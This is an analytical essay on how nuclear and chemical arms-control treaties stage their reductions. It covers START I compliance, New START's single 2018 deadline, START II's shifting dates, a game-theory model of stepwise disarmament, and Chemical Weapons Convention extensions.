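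Other work also ran close to the deadline. The United States destroyed its last Minuteman III silo near Grand Forks, North Dakota, on 24 August 2001. Ukraine destroyed its last SS-24 silo on 30 October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Current Strategic Nuclear Forces of the Former Soviet Union* (2002). That was 36 days before the deadline, although Bleek writes in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions* that all three of the smaller successor states met their obligations well in advance.

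Ukraine was late partly because the treaty's text implied that a government had to eliminate an entire missile at once, and the parties could not agree on how to remove the fuel from the SS-24's stages safely. An agreement signed in Geneva in December 2000 allowed Ukraine to eliminate the missiles in two steps, beginning with the parts that held each missile together, according to an undated bulletin from the US government's International Information Programs.

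Russia had less to do than the United States in the final months. In July 2001 the Soviet successor states were already 12 warheads under the overall limit, but they were still 462 over the limit on missile warheads and about 16 tonnes over the limit on throw-weight. Throw-weight had no interim limit, yet by July 1997 they had made 58 percent of the cut that remained when the treaty entered into force. This fits the suggestion that throw-weight would fall anyway as they retired missiles.

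### Did Russia keep to 22 heavy missiles a year?

The table compares the number of SS-18s that Russia declared with the most it could have had. That maximum assumes that the successors started with 308 and, in each completed treaty year, destroyed only the 22 launchers that the letters of July 1991 required.

| | July 1997 | Jan 1998 | July 1998 | Jan 1999 | Jan 2000 | July 2001 | Jan 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
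| Declared SS-18s | 186 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 | 166 | 150 |
| Most allowed at 22 a year | 264 | 242 | 242 | 220 | 198 | 176 | 154 |

Russia was below the scheduled number at every date, but it did not keep up the yearly pace of cuts. Its declared number stayed at 180 from January 1998 to January 2000 and had fallen by only 14 by July 2001.

The US government read the letters as not allowing a pause like this, even when Russia was ahead of schedule. Under that reading, Russia should have cut its SS-18 silos from 180 in January 1998 to 158 within a year and to 154 the year after. It reached 154 only in late 2001, when, according to the Moscow centre, it destroyed a number of silos to comply.

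The State Department's announcements at the first and last deadlines do not mention the missed annual minimum. Washington may have been satisfied that Russia was ahead of the cumulative schedule, or the two governments may have settled the matter privately. Either way, the annual minimum did not produce the steady reduction promised in the letters.

### Complaints about compliance

On the day of the final deadline, Secretary of State Colin Powell announced that the United States and Russia had met the final ceilings (State Department, *START Treaty Final Reductions Achieved, Powell Says*, 2001). Neither government accused the other of exceeding a limit at the time.

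Russia was less satisfied. Its Foreign Ministry said that Russia had fully honoured its obligations and that it expected the United States to reach the treaty's levels too. It added that it had "questions relating to the fulfillment of a number of obligations" but expected to settle them soon. The statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy, does not specify the questions. They could have concerned the numbers, or the rules on inspections, conversions or missile tests. The State Department's later reports on treaty compliance may contain a formal finding.

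### Did the limits force the cuts?

Good compliance does not prove that a treaty changed anything, according to *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), by the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom. The paper argues that governments mostly sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. It was a response to scholars who had observed that governments keep most of their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. The paper proposes judging a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it moves governments from what they would have done without it. Governments can gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so high compliance with shallow treaties is poor evidence that deep ones can do without enforcement.

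START I's first phase fits their argument well. The United States met the limits before they were legally binding, and the successor states met them with more than a thousand warheads to spare. The second phase fits almost as well. The successor states were 952 warheads below the limit, and the United States had to cut only eight in the last eleven months.

The US cuts of late 2001 are harder to explain without the treaty. Neither aging missiles nor a wish to save money explains why the United States removed a thousand warheads from its count between August and December, just before the deadline. The final limit very probably determined the timing of these cuts.

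Whether it determined how far the United States would cut is less clear. In November 2001, a few weeks before the deadline, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would reduce its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 operationally deployed warheads over the next ten years. START I counted attributed warheads, which are a different unit, but the planned cuts were still far deeper than the treaty required. His administration evidently did not think it needed the 6,000 warheads the treaty allowed.

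Congress may also have influenced the US numbers. If a law forbade the military to go below START I's levels, US forces would have stopped just under 6,000 whatever the military preferred. The declared totals would look the same if the military had chosen to stop there. US defence legislation from the late 1990s would show whether there was such a law.

Russia's missiles and submarines were wearing out, so its very small slack under the limit on missile warheads is weaker evidence than it seems that the limit was forcing cuts. The Moscow centre concludes that Russia's reductions in land-based missiles depended mainly on when the missiles reached the end of their service lives. Submarines could last 25 to 30 years with major repairs every seven or eight years, but only 10 to 15 without them, and Russia was not doing enough repairs.

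This decline had gone further than the declared figures showed. In January 2002 Russia declared 20 missile submarines with 1,744 warheads, but US intelligence, cited by the centre, judged that only ten were fit for active duty, with about 900 warheads. The limit affected which weapons Russia destroyed and when, most clearly with the SS-18 silos, but it probably had little effect on how many usable weapons Russia had.

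The totals after the deadline support the same conclusion. The final limits did not change, but Russia's total kept falling, from 5,518 warheads to 3,909 in January 2009. The US total fell much less, from 5,949 to 5,576. These later figures come from the official *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*. If the ceiling had been causing Russia's reductions, its total should have levelled off near the ceiling, as the US total did.

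Even when its targets are undemanding and force no cuts, a treaty limit can matter because it prevents a party from building its forces back up beyond it. A government that had cut early could not go back above START I's ceilings if relations worsened or a new president wanted more weapons. The gap between a country's forces and the ceiling does not measure this benefit, since a large gap may mean either that nobody wanted to return to the ceiling or that the treaty discouraged anyone from planning to.

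Some forces grew where the limits allowed it. The Soviet Union had 618 warheads on mobile land-based missiles in 1990, and Russia had 720 in July 2001, still well under the separate limit of 1,100. Russia declared six Blackjack bombers in January 1999 and 15 in July 2001. These increases were small, and the overall total kept falling.

Russia was unlikely to build up its arsenal much with or without the treaty. The factory at Votkinsk could make 40 to 50 of the new SS-27 missiles a year, but for lack of money it made no more than ten. Each counted as one warhead, while many of the older missiles carried six or ten, so production was far too low to replace them.

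The United States could have rebuilt its forces much more quickly. START I did not require either side to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles, and Bleek cites estimates of more than 5,000 warheads in the US reserve and more than 13,000 in Russia's. The US missiles that had warheads removed in 2001 were still in service, and without the treaty the United States could legally have put the warheads back.

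## Why did New START have one deadline, and how was it reached?

New START's central limits allowed each side 700 deployed delivery vehicles, 1,550 warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Article II required each party to be within all three limits by 5 February 2018, seven years after the treaty entered into force, "and thereafter until its expiration". Until then, the treaty's inspections and data exchanges applied in full, but neither party had to limit its missiles, bombers or warheads.

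New START had a ten-year term, so without the 2021 extension its limits would have applied for only three years. START I's first interim limits took effect three years into its fifteen-year term.

New START also let each party determine the composition and structure of its own forces, which the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* interprets as freedom to decide how to meet the limits by the end of the seven years. A party could retire submarines or bombers, for example, or keep its missiles and remove warheads from them. New START had no equivalent of START I's separate ceilings on heavy missiles, mobile missiles and throw-weight.

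### The Moscow Treaty's single date

The Moscow Treaty, which Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed on 24 May 2002, was the model for New START's single deadline. Each side was to have no more than 2,200 strategic warheads on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire unless the two governments extended it. The Congressional Research Service report *Nuclear Arms Control* points out that the treaty set no interim limits and no pace for the cuts. A government could pause or reverse its cuts, provided it was at 2,200 or below on the last day. If the treaty then lapsed, it could in theory go back above 2,200 immediately.

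This design suited Washington more than Moscow. Russia had asked for a treaty like START I, with counting rules and a requirement to destroy weapons removed from service. The Bush administration at first wanted no formal treaty, and Pentagon officials wanted to be able to increase US forces as well as reduce them. During the talks, the United States reportedly proposed a clause letting either side briefly exceed the limit if world events warranted it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the final treaty did not need this clause because, without interim limits, either side could exceed 2,200 at any time before the last day.

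Each government had to report its total only once, on 31 December 2012. The Congressional Research Service saw one advantage in having no interim limits. If the two sides counted differently before the final limits took effect, as the treaty allowed, neither could accuse the other of a breach.

The limit never took effect. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty on 5 February 2011, almost 23 months before the date.

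Christopher Ford, a critic of the Obama administration's arms control policy, objected to the single deadline a month after New START was signed. He noted in *“New START” Eliminates Arms Limits For Seven Years* (2010) that START I had already expired, that the new treaty cancelled the Moscow Treaty, and that it had no phased "stepping stones". Neither arsenal would therefore be under any numerical limit until the seven years were up.

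Ford was right about the law, but the practical loss was small. He conceded that the Moscow Treaty's limit applied only at a single point in time. In September 2012, under New START's counting rules, the United States declared 1,722 warheads and Russia declared 1,499. Both counts were below the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200, though the comparison is rough because the US count under that treaty also included bomber weapons stored at the bases. Ford expected most Senate conservatives not to mind the gap, and the Senate approved New START in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

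### Why there were no interim limits

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief US negotiator, described New START to the Senate in June 2010 as a hybrid. It combined verification from START I with the Moscow Treaty's freedom for each party to choose its own forces and "how reductions will be made" (Gottemoeller, 2010, *The New START Treaty*). She called this flexibility the Moscow Treaty's great contribution and gave the same account to the journal Security Index in 2011.

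The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), its report recommending ratification, adds two reasons for the simpler limits. When the United States negotiated START I, it had little confidence that the Soviet Union would comply, but by 2010 both countries had a record of meeting such obligations. Both also wanted lower costs and more freedom in how they met the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) gives similar reasons for the lack of separate ceilings on particular weapons. The two governments worried less than before about which weapons were destabilizing, and the United States wanted to keep its options open.

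These are stated reasons for flexibility in general, and none mentions interim limits. Freedom over how to make reductions may well have been meant to include freedom over when, but that is an inference. The administration answered more than 1,000 questions for the Senate's record, and those answers may include a direct explanation.

Another possible reason, also an inference, is that the cuts were small, so there was less to divide into stages. When New START took effect, the United States was 250 warheads above the final limit and Russia was already below it, while START I had required each side to cut more than 4,000 from its 1990 total. An expert interviewed by the Carnegie Endowment (2010) made a similar comparison and called the new treaty less impressive "by sheer numbers".

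Washington had also not finished deciding what to cut. Its 2010 plan totaled 720 delivery vehicles, 20 more than the limit. When the Senate committee asked why the plan did not specify all the cuts, Defense Secretary Robert Gates said the Pentagon wanted to be able to modify it as circumstances changed. An interim limit might have forced Washington to make some of those choices earlier.

The negotiators were short of time as well. START I expired in December 2009 before the new treaty was finished, and the whole negotiation took about a year, compared with more than nine for START I. Interim levels would have given them two more sets of numbers to negotiate. They also knew that START I's first interim limits had left both sides plenty of slack, although there is no evidence that this influenced them.

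### What the two sides declared

The table gives the totals each side declared in the six-monthly data exchanges. "Vehicles" means deployed delivery vehicles, and "launchers" means all launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

| | US vehicles | US warheads | US launchers | Russian vehicles | Russian warheads | Russian launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit from Feb 2018** | **700** | **1,550** | **800** | **700** | **1,550** | **800** |
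| Feb 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 1,124 | 521 | 1,537 | 865 |
| Sept 2011 | 822 | 1,790 | 1,043 | 516 | 1,566 | 871 |
| March 2012 | 812 | 1,737 | 1,040 | 494 | 1,492 | 881 |
| Sept 2012 | 806 | 1,722 | – | 491 | 1,499 | – |
| March 2013 | 792 | 1,654 | – | 492 | 1,480 | – |
| Sept 2013 | – | – | – | – | 1,400 | – |
| March 2014 | 778 | 1,585 | 952 | 498 | 1,512 | 906 |
| Sept 2014 | 794 | 1,642 | – | 528 | 1,643 | – |
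| March 2015 | 785 | 1,597 | – | 515 | 1,582 | – |
| Sept 2015 | – | below 1,550 | – | – | 1,648 | – |
| March 2016 | 741 | 1,481 | 878 | 521 | 1,735 | 856 |
| Sept 2016 | 681 | 1,367 | 848 | 508 | 1,796 | 847 |
| Sept 2017 | 660 | 1,393 | 800 | below 700 | 1,561 | below 800 |
| Feb 2018 | 652 | 1,350 | 800 | 527 | 1,444 | 779 |

These are official numbers. Inside Defense reprinted the first set. Most of those up to September 2014 come from the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011) and its later editions from April 2012, November 2012, April 2013, April 2014 and January 2015. Kristensen (2015), *New START Treaty Count*, gives the March 2015 figures. The website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2016) reproduces the State Department's data for both 2016 exchanges, and its 2018 post reproduces the data for February 2018. The US figures for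 September 2017 are from Brookings (2018).

Two of the Russian warhead totals are calculated from reported differences. Kristensen's *New START Data Shows Russian Increases and US Decreases* (2016) reported that Russia had added 87 warheads since September 2015, which puts the September 2015 total at 1,648. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START Data* (2017) put Russia 11 warheads above the limit in September 2017. The State Department's other fact sheets would supply the values shown as dashes and add the March 2017 data exchange.

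### How the United States came down

The United States had much more to cut than Russia. In February 2011 it exceeded the final limits by 182 delivery vehicles, 250 warheads, and 324 launchers and bombers. Russia exceeded only the limit on launchers and bombers, by 65.

According to the Senate committee, the Pentagon planned in 2010 to keep up to 420 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles and up to 60 nuclear bombers. That could total 720, which is 20 over the treaty's limit of 700. By September 2016 the military was removing the missiles from 50 of its 450 silos, which would leave 400 land-based missiles and bring the total down to 700. So by then, at the latest, the Pentagon had decided to take the 20 cuts from the land-based force.

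The totals also suggest that the United States removed disused equipment before it cut its working force. In 2010 that force consisted of 450 silos, 336 launch tubes on 14 submarines and 94 bombers, or 880 in all. The first declaration under New START listed 1,124 launchers and bombers, 244 more (both totals are calculated). The extra items probably included silos that had stood empty since the Air Force retired 50 Peacekeeper and 50 Minuteman missiles, and B-1 bombers that no longer had a nuclear role. Both had still counted under START I. By March 2016 the US total had fallen to 878, about the size of the 2010 working force.

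The cuts to operational forces came late. In the six months to September 2016, the number of deployed delivery vehicles fell by 60. Kristensen, in *New START Data Shows Russian Warhead Increase Before Expected Decrease*, attributes the drop to the US military converting some B-52H bombers to a purely conventional role, deactivating four launch tubes on each submarine, and emptying the 50 silos. The last reductions, in 2017, were of bombers and submarine tubes.

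New START's rules for conversion and elimination were far less demanding than START I's. Under START I, a silo stopped counting only after its owner had dug it out to a depth of eight metres or blown it up to a depth of six. Under New START, the United States could also leave the 50 emptied silos in place, because they counted toward the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700.

The United States was below the limit of 1,550 warheads by September 2015 and the limit of 700 delivery vehicles a year later, and it met the last limit, on launchers and bombers, in August 2017. Fedasiuk (2018) reported in *U.S., Russia Meet New START Limits* that Russia complained it could not confirm that the United States had made some converted Trident launchers and B-52H bombers incapable of using nuclear weapons, and that Washington had arbitrarily relabelled some silos as training facilities.

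Although New START had no interim limits, the United States did not leave most of its cuts to the end. It had made 53 percent of its required cut in launchers and bombers by March 2014 and 76 percent by March 2016 (calculated from the table). Under START I, which did have interim limits, it left more than a third of its warhead cuts to the last four months. But disused silos and bombers are easy to give up early, so the New START record is weak evidence of how a government would pace cuts to weapons it still wanted.

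In February 2018 the US total for launchers and bombers was at the limit of 800, and it was still 800 that September. US warheads were 200 below their limit in February and then rose by 48. The limit on launchers and bombers was evidently the one that constrained US forces.

### Russia above the limit

Russia's warhead count rose and fell on the way to the final limit, which the treaty allowed. It started 13 warheads below the limit, and Kristensen noted in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that Russia had met it seven years early. By September 2011 the count was 16 above the limit. It then fell to 1,400 in 2013 and climbed for three years to 1,796 in September 2016, 246 over the limit. In the next 17 months Russia removed 352 warheads from its count and reached 1,444.

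Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear forces for FAS, attributed the rise mainly to new Borei-class submarines. Russia was bringing them into service before it had retired the older submarines and missiles they were to replace, so warheads on both the old and new systems counted during the changeover.

Others read the same numbers as a build-up. In September 2014, when Russia's total passed the US total by one warhead, hawks in the United States blamed the Obama administration, and Russian news media celebrated "parity". The public had little to judge by, because a New START fact sheet contained just six numbers, whereas the two governments had published extensive data under START I. After Russia's unexplained increase in 2011, Kristensen warned in *New START Data* that the treaty was already adding to uncertainty about both forces.

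In 2016 Kristensen judged the increase temporary and wrote that Russia's compliance by 2018 was not in doubt. US military planners seemed unworried too. The Pentagon had concluded in 2012 that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage by any plausible expansion of its forces, even by cheating. Kristensen's forecast was correct, although the treaty did not require Russia to begin reductions in 2016.

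Retiring old weapons seems to explain only part of the drop. *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (Kristensen, 2018) reports that Russia also removed warheads from some missiles that stayed in service in order to meet the limit. The published totals are consistent with this. Between September 2016 and February 2018, Russia's deployed delivery vehicles rose from 508 to 527 while its warheads fell by a fifth, so the average load dropped from 3.5 warheads to 2.7 (calculated). Replacing missiles that carried many warheads with others that carried fewer would also lower the average, so the totals alone don't prove that Russia removed warheads from missiles in service. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* concludes that the limit forced Russia to reduce its normal warhead loadings.

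Under New START, Russia was adding new submarines and had enough warheads to fill them, but it still reduced its deployed warheads just before the deadline. The number remained low afterwards, with Russia declaring 1,420 in September 2018. This is stronger evidence that the limit constrained Russia than its record under START I, when much of its force was wearing out anyway.

A schedule like START I's might have prohibited the peak. START I's interim limits required the United States to make 31 percent of its total warhead cut, measured from 1990, by month 36 and 57 percent by month 60. Under New START, the United States had to cut 250 warheads. Applying START I's percentages to that cut, and the same ceilings to both sides, gives limits of 1,723 warheads from February 2014 and 1,657 from February 2016. These limits are hypothetical, and no negotiator is known to have proposed them.

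| | Hypothetical ceiling | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 1,723 | 1,585 | 1,512 |
| September 2014 | 1,723 | 1,642 | 1,643 |
| September 2015 | 1,723 | below 1,550 | 1,648 |
| March 2016 | 1,657 | 1,481 | 1,735 |
| September 2016 | 1,657 | 1,367 | 1,796 |
| September 2017 | 1,657 | 1,393 | 1,561 |

The United States would have been within these ceilings at every date shown. Russia would have met the first ceiling but exceeded the second by 78 warheads in March 2016 and by 139 in September. The result depends on the level chosen, since a ceiling of 1,800 would have allowed Russia's entire increase.

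Russia would probably not have broken such a limit if the treaty had contained one. It could have taken warheads off its missiles two years sooner or retired its older submarines before loading the new ones. Its negotiators might also have foreseen the overlap and held out for a higher interim level.

An interim limit would have given both governments an agreed way to judge whether the increase mattered, which the public argument of 2014 to 2016 lacked. But if the new submarines had arrived on time and the old ones had retired late, the limit would also have turned a temporary overlap that was lawful under New START into a treaty violation. Relations were already poor after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and by 2016 Kristensen was calling New START one of the few bright spots left.

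## What do interim deadlines add, and what happens when one slips?

Interim deadlines protect a party that keeps its promises from one that does not. A government that scraps half its missiles at once is badly exposed if its rival scraps none. If both sides cut in small steps and check each other after each step, either can stop when the other does, having cut only one step more than its rival. A government that makes its first cuts on time also gives some evidence that it will make the later ones, although the evidence is weak if the first cuts were easy to make.

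The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the weapons outright, is unusual in giving reasons for its stages. They appear in OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the treaty's verification annex. (The OPCW, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, runs the inspections.) The order of destruction is meant to respect the parties' interest in "undiminished security during the destruction period", build confidence early, and let them gain experience. The last reason is a practical one, unrelated to cheating, because destroying nerve agents safely is difficult industrial work and a small first batch shows whether a plant can do it.

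### A game of disarmament by steps

Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, model the argument about exposure mathematically. They start with a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both gain by cooperating, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. In this variant, each player has a third option, called Painful, which leaves both badly off. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's.

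| | B cooperates | B defects | B plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| A defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| A plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

If nobody disarms, both players defect and get 1 each. In the version with disarmament, they can first take turns permanently giving up options. As soon as one of them declines to give up more, they play the game with the options that remain.

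A goes first and gives up Defect. If B keeps that option and defects, A's best reply is Painful, and each gets 0.5. If B also gives up Defect, cooperating becomes the best choice for both, and each gets 3. So B follows, and A, foreseeing this, is willing to go first. The first step is safe only because A can still hurt a partner who does not reciprocate.

Without Painful, this is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the scheme fails. If A gives up Defect, B can defect and get 4 while A can only cooperate, so A never gives it up. Deng and Conitzer solve this by letting the players give up Defect gradually. Each player has a maximum probability of defecting, which starts at 1. They note that this limit could also stand for a quantity, such as the share of a player's resources committed to an action. In that case, it resembles a ceiling on weapons.

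If A's limit is *a*, B's limit is *b*, and both defect as much as they are allowed to, their formula for A's payoff simplifies to:

A's payoff = 3 + *a* − 3*b*

Players A and B each gain a little from their own limit and lose three times as much from the other's. Suppose they take turns halving their limits. The next table, calculated from this formula, shows what each would get if the disarming stopped after a given turn.

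| | A's limit | B's limit | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A halves | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B halves | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| A halves | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| B halves | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| After many more steps | near 0 | near 0 | near 3 | near 3 |

If A cut its limit from 1 to 0 in one step, B could stop reducing and get 4, which is more than the 3 it would get from full disarmament. When A only halves its limit, B gets 2.5 by stopping and nearly 3 by continuing, so B continues. A also risks less, because its payoff falls to 0.5 if B stops, instead of to 0.

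With these payoffs, B has no reason to stop as long as A's new limit is at least a third of B's, so no single cut may exceed two-thirds. Because the payoffs are invented, that figure is no guide for a real treaty. But the largest safe cut is a proportion of what remains, so the biggest cuts in absolute terms can come first. START I instead put its fastest cuts last, though even its last phase lowered the warhead ceiling by only a quarter.

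The scheme also breaks down if the players know which step is the last. Whoever is due to take that step does better by skipping it, because there is no later cooperation to lose. The other player expects this and refuses to take the step before, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier step. Deng and Conitzer therefore have the disarming end with probability δ after each step, so that neither player ever knows that a step is the last. Each new limit must then be at least 1 ÷ (3(1 − δ)) times the old one.

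The more likely the process is to break down, the smaller each cut has to be. The two-thirds figure applies when δ, the chance of stopping after each step, is close to zero. The largest safe cut is 63 percent when δ is 10 percent and a third when δ is 50 percent, and no cut is safe when δ is 67 percent (calculated from the paper's condition).

Arms treaties usually have a known final date. Deng and Conitzer prove that a fixed number of steps still comes close to the same result if there are enough of them. In the halving game, a player's tenth cut lowers its limit from about 0.002 to 0.001, so the player gains almost nothing by skipping it.

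Their general theorem covers any two-player game in which players can give up part of an option at a time. If an outcome gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone, some sequence of steps leads to payoffs at least that good. When players can only give up whole options, there may be no such sequence, and checking for one can take impractically long in large games. *Disarmament Games With Resource*, a follow-up, reaches similar results for players who give up resources, each of which may be used in several strategies.

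The model makes strong assumptions. Its two players know each other's payoffs, see every step the other takes, can respond at once, and cannot take back what they have given up. Because neither player doubts the other's aims, the model supports the claim that small steps limit losses but not the claim that they test intentions.

The most important assumption is that each side sees the other's steps in time. Suppose B only pretends to halve its limit, and A finds out after halving its own a second time. A's limit is then 0.25 and B's is still 1, so B gets 3.25, more than the 3 it would get from honest disarmament. If every violation stays hidden for one extra step, the largest safe cut drops from two-thirds to 42 percent. Both figures come from extending Deng and Conitzer's game and are not in their paper. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a promise not to take a particular action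 as perhaps the simplest kind that others can verify afterwards. In a staged reduction, that verification has to happen before the next step. START I's six-monthly data exchanges met this condition in principle, since even its shortest phases lasted two years.

### What stages can cost

A schedule that limits only totals lets each government choose which weapons to cut first. It can fill the early stages with weapons it was going to retire anyway and leave the cuts it least wants to make until the end. If the treaty collapses halfway, those cuts never happen. Ceilings on particular weapons can prevent this, but governments then lose the flexibility that New START's negotiators wanted.

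Unforeseen events can also make a treaty's limits unsuitable. *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, an article in the American Political Science Review, argues that governments protect themselves against such events by limiting how long an agreement lasts. In the random sample of agreements it studied, governments used fixed durations more often when uncertainty was high. An expiry date lets them renegotiate terms that no longer suit them. An interim limit adds another number that may turn out wrong while the treaty is still in force.

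Interim deadlines also give governments more occasions to accuse each other and more numbers to haggle over. *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* models agreements as a round of bargaining followed by a long period of enforcement. In line with the usual view, it finds that concern for the future makes agreements easier to enforce, because cheating now would forfeit later benefits. But the same concern can make governments bargain harder and hold out longer, since they will have to live with the terms. The model does not deal with stages, but one can infer from it that they help with enforcement without making bargaining easier. That favours settling all the numbers in one negotiation, as START I did, over holding new talks before each step.

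### START II's two deadlines

Bush and Russian President Boris Yeltsin signed START II on 3 January 1993, almost two years before START I took effect. START II set two deadlines. By the first, each side could have no more than 4,250 warheads, with at most 1,200 on land-based missiles that carried more than one warhead and at most 650 on heavy missiles. By the second, the overall limit fell to 3,500, and each side had to take the harder step of giving up all its heavy missiles and all other multiple-warhead land-based missiles.

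The *START II Treaty* set its first deadline at seven years after START I's entry into force and its second at 1 January 2003. When the presidents signed it, they did not know when START I would take effect. If it had done so that month, the deadlines would have been almost three years apart. It took effect on 5 December 1994, so the first deadline fell on 5 December 2001, leaving less than 13 months for the last stage. If START I had been delayed until after 1 January 1996, the first deadline would have fallen after the second.

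Another clause could have put the final deadline before the interim one, even without further delay. If the two governments agreed on a programme of assistance within a year of START II's entry into force, they had to meet the final limits by the end of 2000, eleven months before the interim deadline. The interim deadline would then have served no purpose.

| | First deadline | Final deadline | Time between them |
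|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 treaty | 5 December 2001 | 1 January 2003 | just under 13 months |
| 1993 treaty, with an assistance programme | 5 December 2001 | 31 December 2000 | none; final deadline comes first |
| 1997 protocol | 31 December 2004 | 31 December 2007 | 3 years |

Yeltsin submitted the treaty to the Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, in June 1995. The US Senate approved it in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4, but the Duma had still not voted when Yeltsin and Clinton met in Helsinki in March 1997. They agreed to allow more time for the reductions, and that September their foreign ministers signed a protocol with the dates in the table. The protocol also dropped the requirement that the reductions finish early if there was an assistance programme.

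FAS's *START II Protocol and Letters on Early Deactivation* (1997) describes an exchange of letters in which both governments promised to disable, by the end of 2003, all the missiles and bombers that the extension gave them until 2007 to eliminate. They could do this by taking the warheads off the missiles, which was much quicker than demolishing silos, so the two sides gave each task its own deadline. Russia added that it expected a further treaty, START III, to be in force well before the 2003 deadline.

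Changing the dates created a new obstacle, because both countries also had to ratify the protocol. According to the FAS chronology of START II, the Duma postponed a vote in December 1998 over US and British strikes on Iraq, and again in April 1999 over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty and the protocol in April 2000 by 288 votes to 131. But the Russian law allowed START II to take effect only if the United States also approved the protocol and a set of 1997 agreements on the ABM Treaty. The Senate had approved only the original 1993 text, and Congress never voted on the whole package.

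Russia declared on 14 June 2002 that it was no longer bound by START II, a day after the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Moscow Treaty, signed three weeks earlier, set lower warhead limits but did not ban multiple-warhead land-based missiles, as Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* (2022) notes. START II's ban on those missiles, its hardest cut and the last on its schedule, was lost.

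The delay also affected US forces. The FAS chronology mentions a 1998 amendment that barred the United States from going below START I's levels until START II took effect. The Senate voted 51 to 47 in June 2000 to loosen the ban, and Congress later dropped it. The ban could explain why the US total stopped just under 6,000 in 2001. Congress may have meant it to press Russia to ratify START II, but it hindered US reductions while the treaty was stalled.

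Disputes over missile defence, Iraq and Yugoslavia would have made START II difficult to ratify whatever its deadlines were, so the schedule did not cause the treaty's failure. But the fixed dates made the delay more damaging, because time for the reductions ran out while the treaty was not in force, and the two governments had to reopen a finished treaty to get more.

### Counting from entry into force or from a fixed date

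Counting deadlines from entry into force gives the parties the full time they negotiated, however late the treaty begins. When START I's ratification ran late, all three of its deadlines moved by the same amount, so the phases kept their length and order. The drawback is that the cuts have no guaranteed date, so a government that wants to keep its weapons longer can delay ratification.

Fixed dates remove that advantage, since a government that stalls only leaves itself less time. They also let ministries and factories plan before the treaty is in force. But if the treaty is long delayed, the dates can become impossible to meet or pass before it takes effect. The protocol used fixed dates for both deadlines, so they stayed three years apart. Had START II taken effect at the start of 2004, each side would have had only a year to reach the first limit.

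START II originally combined the drawbacks of both kinds of deadline. Its final deadline was fixed, but its first moved back if START I was delayed, so any delay shortened the time between them.

Deadlines counted from entry into force work differently in a treaty with many parties, because governments join at different times. The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997, and its deadlines run from that day even for states that join later. Libya joined in January 2004, almost seven years into a ten-year schedule, so its deadlines were in practice fixed dates, some of which had already passed. The treaty has special rules for states, such as Iraq, that join more than ten years after it took effect.

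### Missed deadlines under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The convention's main schedule covers Category 1 weapons, which include sarin, VX and mustard agents. The yearly rates in the table are calculated.

| Deadline | Minimum share destroyed | Average rate since the previous deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 1% | 0.3% a year |
| 29 April 2002 | 20% | 9.5% a year |
| 29 April 2004 | 45% | 12.5% a year |
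| 29 April 2007 | 100% | 18.3% a year |

Each country had to destroy the same percentage of its own stock, whereas START I put both sides under the same ceilings. Russia declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, so the 45 percent stage required Russia to destroy roughly 18,000 tons and the United States 12,600 (calculated). As in START I, the pace was fastest at the end. For the less dangerous categories, the parties had to destroy equal amounts each year and finish within five years.

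Unlike START I, the convention has a procedure for governments that fall behind. A government that expected to miss an interim deadline could ask for more time at least 180 days in advance, giving its reasons and a plan for meeting the next one. Even if the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a vote, agreed, the government still had to reach the next cumulative percentage on schedule. A separate rule allowed the Conference to extend the final deadline, but not beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after the treaty took effect.

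Russia needed extra time even for the first 1 percent. The Conference later gave it until April 2007, the original deadline for destroying everything, to reach 20 percent. The United States met the first two deadlines and received an extension to the end of 2007 for the 45 percent stage. In December 2006 the Conference extended both countries' final deadline to April 2012, the latest date the treaty allowed.

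| | Declared stock | Final deadline | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 tons | April 2007, no extension requested | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 tons (estimate) | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 tons (estimate) | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Russia | about 40,000 tons | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 tons | April 2012 | July 2023 |

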